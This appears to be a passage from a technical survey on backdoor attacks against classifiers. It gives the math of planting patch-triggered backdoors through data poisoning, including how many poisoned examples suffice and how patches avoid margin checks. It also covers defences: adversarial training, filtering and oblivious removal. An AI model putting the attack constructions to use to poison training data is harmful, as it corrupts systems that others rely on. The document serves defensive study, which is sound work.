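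Adding a multiple of the patch η to the true weights w gives a backdoored classifier with weights w + tKη. Clean inputs are perpendicular to η, so their scores don't change. A patched input's score gains an extra tK‖η‖₂², which outweighs the rest of the score once K is large enough. In MNIST, the corner pixels are almost always blank, so a patch placed there is nearly perpendicular to the clean inputs.

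The adversary also needs enough planted examples to make every error-free classifier learn the backdoor, not only the one constructed here. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, where δ is now the probability that the attack fails and ε is the share of patched inputs that may escape it. For 784 pixels, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, that is about 7,900 examples, ignoring constants. This doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, because they contain no evidence about the unused directions. In a training set of ten million, 7,900 examples would be less than 0.1%.

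Against a particular learning algorithm, the adversary may need far fewer planted examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can be enough against a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and an ℓ2 penalty. The planted example points in a random direction and is long enough to outweigh the clean examples in that direction. The adversary needs to know only general facts about the training, such as the number of examples and the greatest length of an input. However, the patch may be longer than γ, and the paper doesn't examine whether a filter for unusual examples would catch the attack.

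Manoj and Blum's adversary doesn't need to know which directions are unused either. In high dimension, a patch of length 1 in a random direction has only about √(s/d) of its length inside the data's subspace. If that part is shorter than γ, the patch is consistent, and the rest of it lies in unused directions. They prove that the attack works with probability 1 − δ once d is at least of order

s log(s/δ)/γ².

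For s = 50, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 43,000 dimensions, ignoring constants. The requirement is stricter than necessary because the proof bounds the patch's entire component in the subspace by γ, although only the component along the true weights can change a label. By the bound on random directions that Fawzi and colleagues used for noise, that component is below γ with probability 1 − δ once d is at least 2 ln(2/δ)/γ², which is about 1,060 dimensions here. In both calculations the patch is ten times as long as the margin.

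### Why a short patch reduces the margin

A learner who knows γ can exclude short patches by insisting on a margin of that size. Suppose it accepts only weights with ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1/γ and requires y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example, which together guarantee a margin of at least γ. Suppose also that the training set contains a positive example x and its patched copy x + η with the label −1. To fit both, the weights must satisfy

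w·x ≥ 1 and w·(x + η) ≤ −1.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives w·η ≤ −2. By Hölder's inequality, |w·η| is at most ‖w‖∗‖η‖, so

‖η‖ ≥ 2/‖w‖∗ ≥ 2γ.

No patch shorter than 2γ can therefore make such a learner fit both examples.

A real training set might not contain both an input and its patched copy, because the adversary draws fresh examples to patch. Manoj and Blum therefore require at least on the order of (R²/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε² clean examples and as many patched ones, where R is the greatest length of a clean input. If one weight vector fitted all of them, it would also satisfy each inequality on most new inputs. It would then satisfy both on at least one input, which is impossible for a short patch.

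The theorem covers ℓ2 patches of length at most γ, although the proof works for any length below 2γ. It shows that the limited learner can't reach zero loss on a sufficiently contaminated sample. The learner can treat this failure as a warning about the data, but can't tell from it which examples to remove.

The same derivation shows that a learner who requires a smaller margin g can rule out patches shorter than 2g. In the worked example, the backdoored classifier has a margin of 0.243, and the patch length of 0.5 is just above twice that. Longer patches reduce the margin less. The table gives the largest margin, L/√(L² + 4), that any linear classifier has on the three training points when the patch is (0, L).

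| Patch length L | Largest margin on the contaminated data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

All these patches are parallel to the true boundary, so they preserve every label. Detecting the longest one from the margin alone would require knowing γ to within 2%, and a learner can't measure γ on data that may be contaminated.

### Memorisation capacity

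Manoj and Blum use a learning problem's memorisation capacity to measure how much room it leaves for backdoors. The capacity is the largest number k of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning the labels +1 and −1 to the sets, some classifier in the class gives each set its assigned label and still agrees with the true rule on a random input with probability 1. The capacity is at least zero and at most the VC dimension.

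They prove that a backdoor attack exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1, where the capacity counts only sets that the adversary can produce by patching the inputs of one class. If the capacity is k, the adversary can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own patch and target label.

For linear classifiers on d-dimensional data that lies in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s, because each unused dimension can hold its own backdoor. If images with 784 pixels lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, the adversary could plant 734 backdoors.

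The capacity is zero for halfspaces through the origin if the inputs fill a convex body, such as a ball, and the true boundary cuts through it. Any other boundary would misclassify the inputs in the wedge between it and the true one, and random inputs fall into that wedge with positive probability. A classifier that always agrees with the true rule on the data must therefore have the same boundary, so it cannot contain a backdoor.

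Data that fill such a body come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so their margin is zero. A positive margin γ always makes some backdoor possible, even if the data use every dimension. Suppose the true boundary passes through the origin, u is its unit normal vector, v is a unit vector perpendicular to u, and no clean input is longer than R. The weights u − cv classify every clean input correctly as long as c is below γ/R. Adding the patch Lv to positive inputs gives them scores of at most R + cR − cL, which is negative once L exceeds R + R/c. A patch slightly longer than R + R²/γ therefore works, provided that inputs may be that long. For R = 10γ this length is 11R, which puts every patched input at least ten times as far from the origin as any clean one, so a simple check on input length would catch the attack.

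Requiring agreement with probability 1 also makes the capacity an all-or-nothing measure. Suppose the inputs fill a thin rectangle, with the first coordinate between −1 and 1 and the second between −0.001 and 0.001, and the true weights are (1, 0). The capacity is zero. Yet the weights (1, −4) misclassify only 0.1% of clean inputs, and they misclassify every positive input once the patch (0, 0.5) is added. Zero capacity therefore rules out only backdoors that don't reduce accuracy on clean inputs at all. A learner who tolerates a few training errors could easily end up with weights like (1, −4).

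### Detecting a backdoor by adversarial training

Manoj and Blum's detection method assumes that the learner knows which patches the adversary could use, such as all vectors shorter than a known γ. The learner looks for the classifier with the smallest robust error on the training set, where the allowed perturbations are exactly these patches. The learner keeps the classifier if that error is at most 2ε and otherwise rejects the training set as contaminated.

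A robust classifier gives x + η the same label as x, so it disagrees with the planted label on nearly every planted example, and each disagreement is a training error. If there are few planted examples, the learner still ends up with a classifier that resists the patch. If there are many, the training error exceeds the threshold and the learner rejects the data. For halfspaces and additive patches from a norm ball, the method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² clean examples.

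Minimising the robust error may be slow, because when some labels are wrong this is the agnostic learning problem, which is hard. Manoj and Blum give halfspaces as a case where the minimisation is efficient, but the algorithms they cite cover clean labels and random label flips, and planted labels are neither.

The paper also tests the idea on MNIST with a neural network, which its theorem doesn't cover. The patch was a faint X in the top-left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and the target label was 0. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3.

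| Share of planted examples | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch succeeds, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch succeeds, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Error on clean test digits, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Robust training error, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |

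After ordinary training, the backdoor always worked, and the error on clean test digits stayed at 1% or 2%, so clean accuracy did not reveal it. Adversarial training almost eliminated the backdoor. The training error exceeded the share of planted examples by only two or three percentage points, which suggests that the network misclassified the planted examples, as the theory predicts. Results for the other nine target labels were similar.

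Robust training error is a less clear warning when few examples are planted. An error of 13% is suspicious only to someone who knows that clean data would give about 9%. But when 5% of the training examples were planted, the adversarially trained network resisted the patch even without a warning.

### Filtering and robust learning

Many defences delete suspicious examples and train on the rest. The spectral signatures filter (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) removes examples that lie far out along the directions in which the features vary most. Shen and Sanghavi (2019) proposed repeatedly retraining on the examples with the lowest loss, in the hope that planted examples have higher loss.

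Manoj and Blum ask whether a robust learner could avoid filtering, and they prove that robust learning and filtering are nearly equivalent, again assuming that the learner knows the possible patches. One direction of the equivalence applies when at most a third of the training set is planted. If a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has low robust error, adversarial training on that set produces a robust classifier.

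In the other direction, they turn any robust learner into a filter:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Delete from each half every example that the other half's classifier gets wrong.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are planted and each classifier has a robust error of 1%. The procedure deletes about 90 of the 9,000 clean examples and about 990 of the 1,000 planted ones, so the planted share falls from 10% to about 0.1%. The proof allows up to a sixth of the examples to be planted, but the robust learner has to tolerate twice the actual share, because a random half of the data may contain more than half of the planted examples.

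Because of the equivalence, researchers lose little by concentrating on filters. The equivalence does not provide a filter or a robust learner, though, and a fast version of it also requires a fast way to minimise robust training error.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company that buys a finished model can't filter the training data, and it may not be able to detect a backdoor by examining the model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious supplier can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

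Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. One of their methods applies when the true labels are numbers close to a linear function of the input, and inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex set. The model can be of any kind, as long as it is accurate on most inputs. To find the answer for an input x*, which the adversary may have chosen, the user does the following:

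1. Draw a random input x from the set.
2. Draw a second input x′ on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the set. Choose its position so that x′, taken alone, is also uniformly distributed over the set.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, and extend the straight line through these two values back to x*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median.

The adversary may have corrupted the model's answers at and around x*. But x and x′ are each typical inputs, so the model is probably accurate at both. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries depends on how certain the user wants to be, not on d.

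The second step requires care. If x* is the centre of a ball and the user picks x′ uniformly along the line, half of the choices fall within half the radius. In 100 dimensions, that inner region contains 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, so an adversary could corrupt the whole region without visibly reducing accuracy.

The correct choice puts both points close to the edge, so extrapolating to the centre magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, the points are typically about 0.99 of the radius from the centre and 0.01 apart, so an error of e in each answer can become an error of about 200e at the centre. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the true value, the theorem requires the model to be within 1/(20d) on most inputs, which is 0.0005 for d = 100. If the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious, a second method reduces the growth in error from order d to order d^0.9. Its answers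 are also correct on average, so the adversary can't push them consistently in one direction.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence against test-time attacks, doesn't help here. It takes a vote among the model's answers at random points close to x*. A malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood, which is too small for the change to affect measured accuracy.

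For linear functions the practical gain is modest, because a user with on the order of d labelled examples could train a new model instead. The user also has to trust that the true labels are nearly linear. Applying the method to a classifier would require its scores, since outputs of only +1 or −1 can't be extrapolated.

The method addresses a different threat from Manoj and Blum's. When inputs fill a convex body with the true boundary running through it, a halfspace cannot have the kind of backdoor the method targets, so the method is useful for nonlinear models. A patch in an unused direction, by contrast, moves the input out of the set where the guarantee applies. A user who knows the set could catch that patch by checking whether the input belongs to it.

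*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by contrast, considers detection when the model is used. The attacker may alter the model in any way, but the defender receives one particular input and has to decide whether it triggers the backdoor. The defender can sometimes do this even when nobody could tell from the model alone that it contains a backdoor.

A user can also replace the suspect model. Lange and colleagues point out that their 2026 robust learning algorithm can do this for normally distributed inputs. The user labels fresh inputs with the untrusted classifier and trains a robust replacement on them. For all but a small share of inputs, no patch of length r or less can change the replacement's answer. The replacement makes roughly the same predictions as the original if the original is close to some robust classifier, but its answers on patched inputs may be wrong.

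Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, consider a bank that buys a loan classifier and worries about both backdoors and test-time attacks. In testable sanitization, as Lange and colleagues describe it, the supplier promises that moving an input by up to some distance rarely changes the classifier's answer. A fast algorithm then either rejects the classifier or produces a similar one that is robust. The algorithm assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs, but the repaired classifier is robust only up to a distance about √d times smaller than the promised one, where d is the number of features. No algorithm can do much better. With 784 features, a promised distance of 2.8 shrinks to about 0.1.
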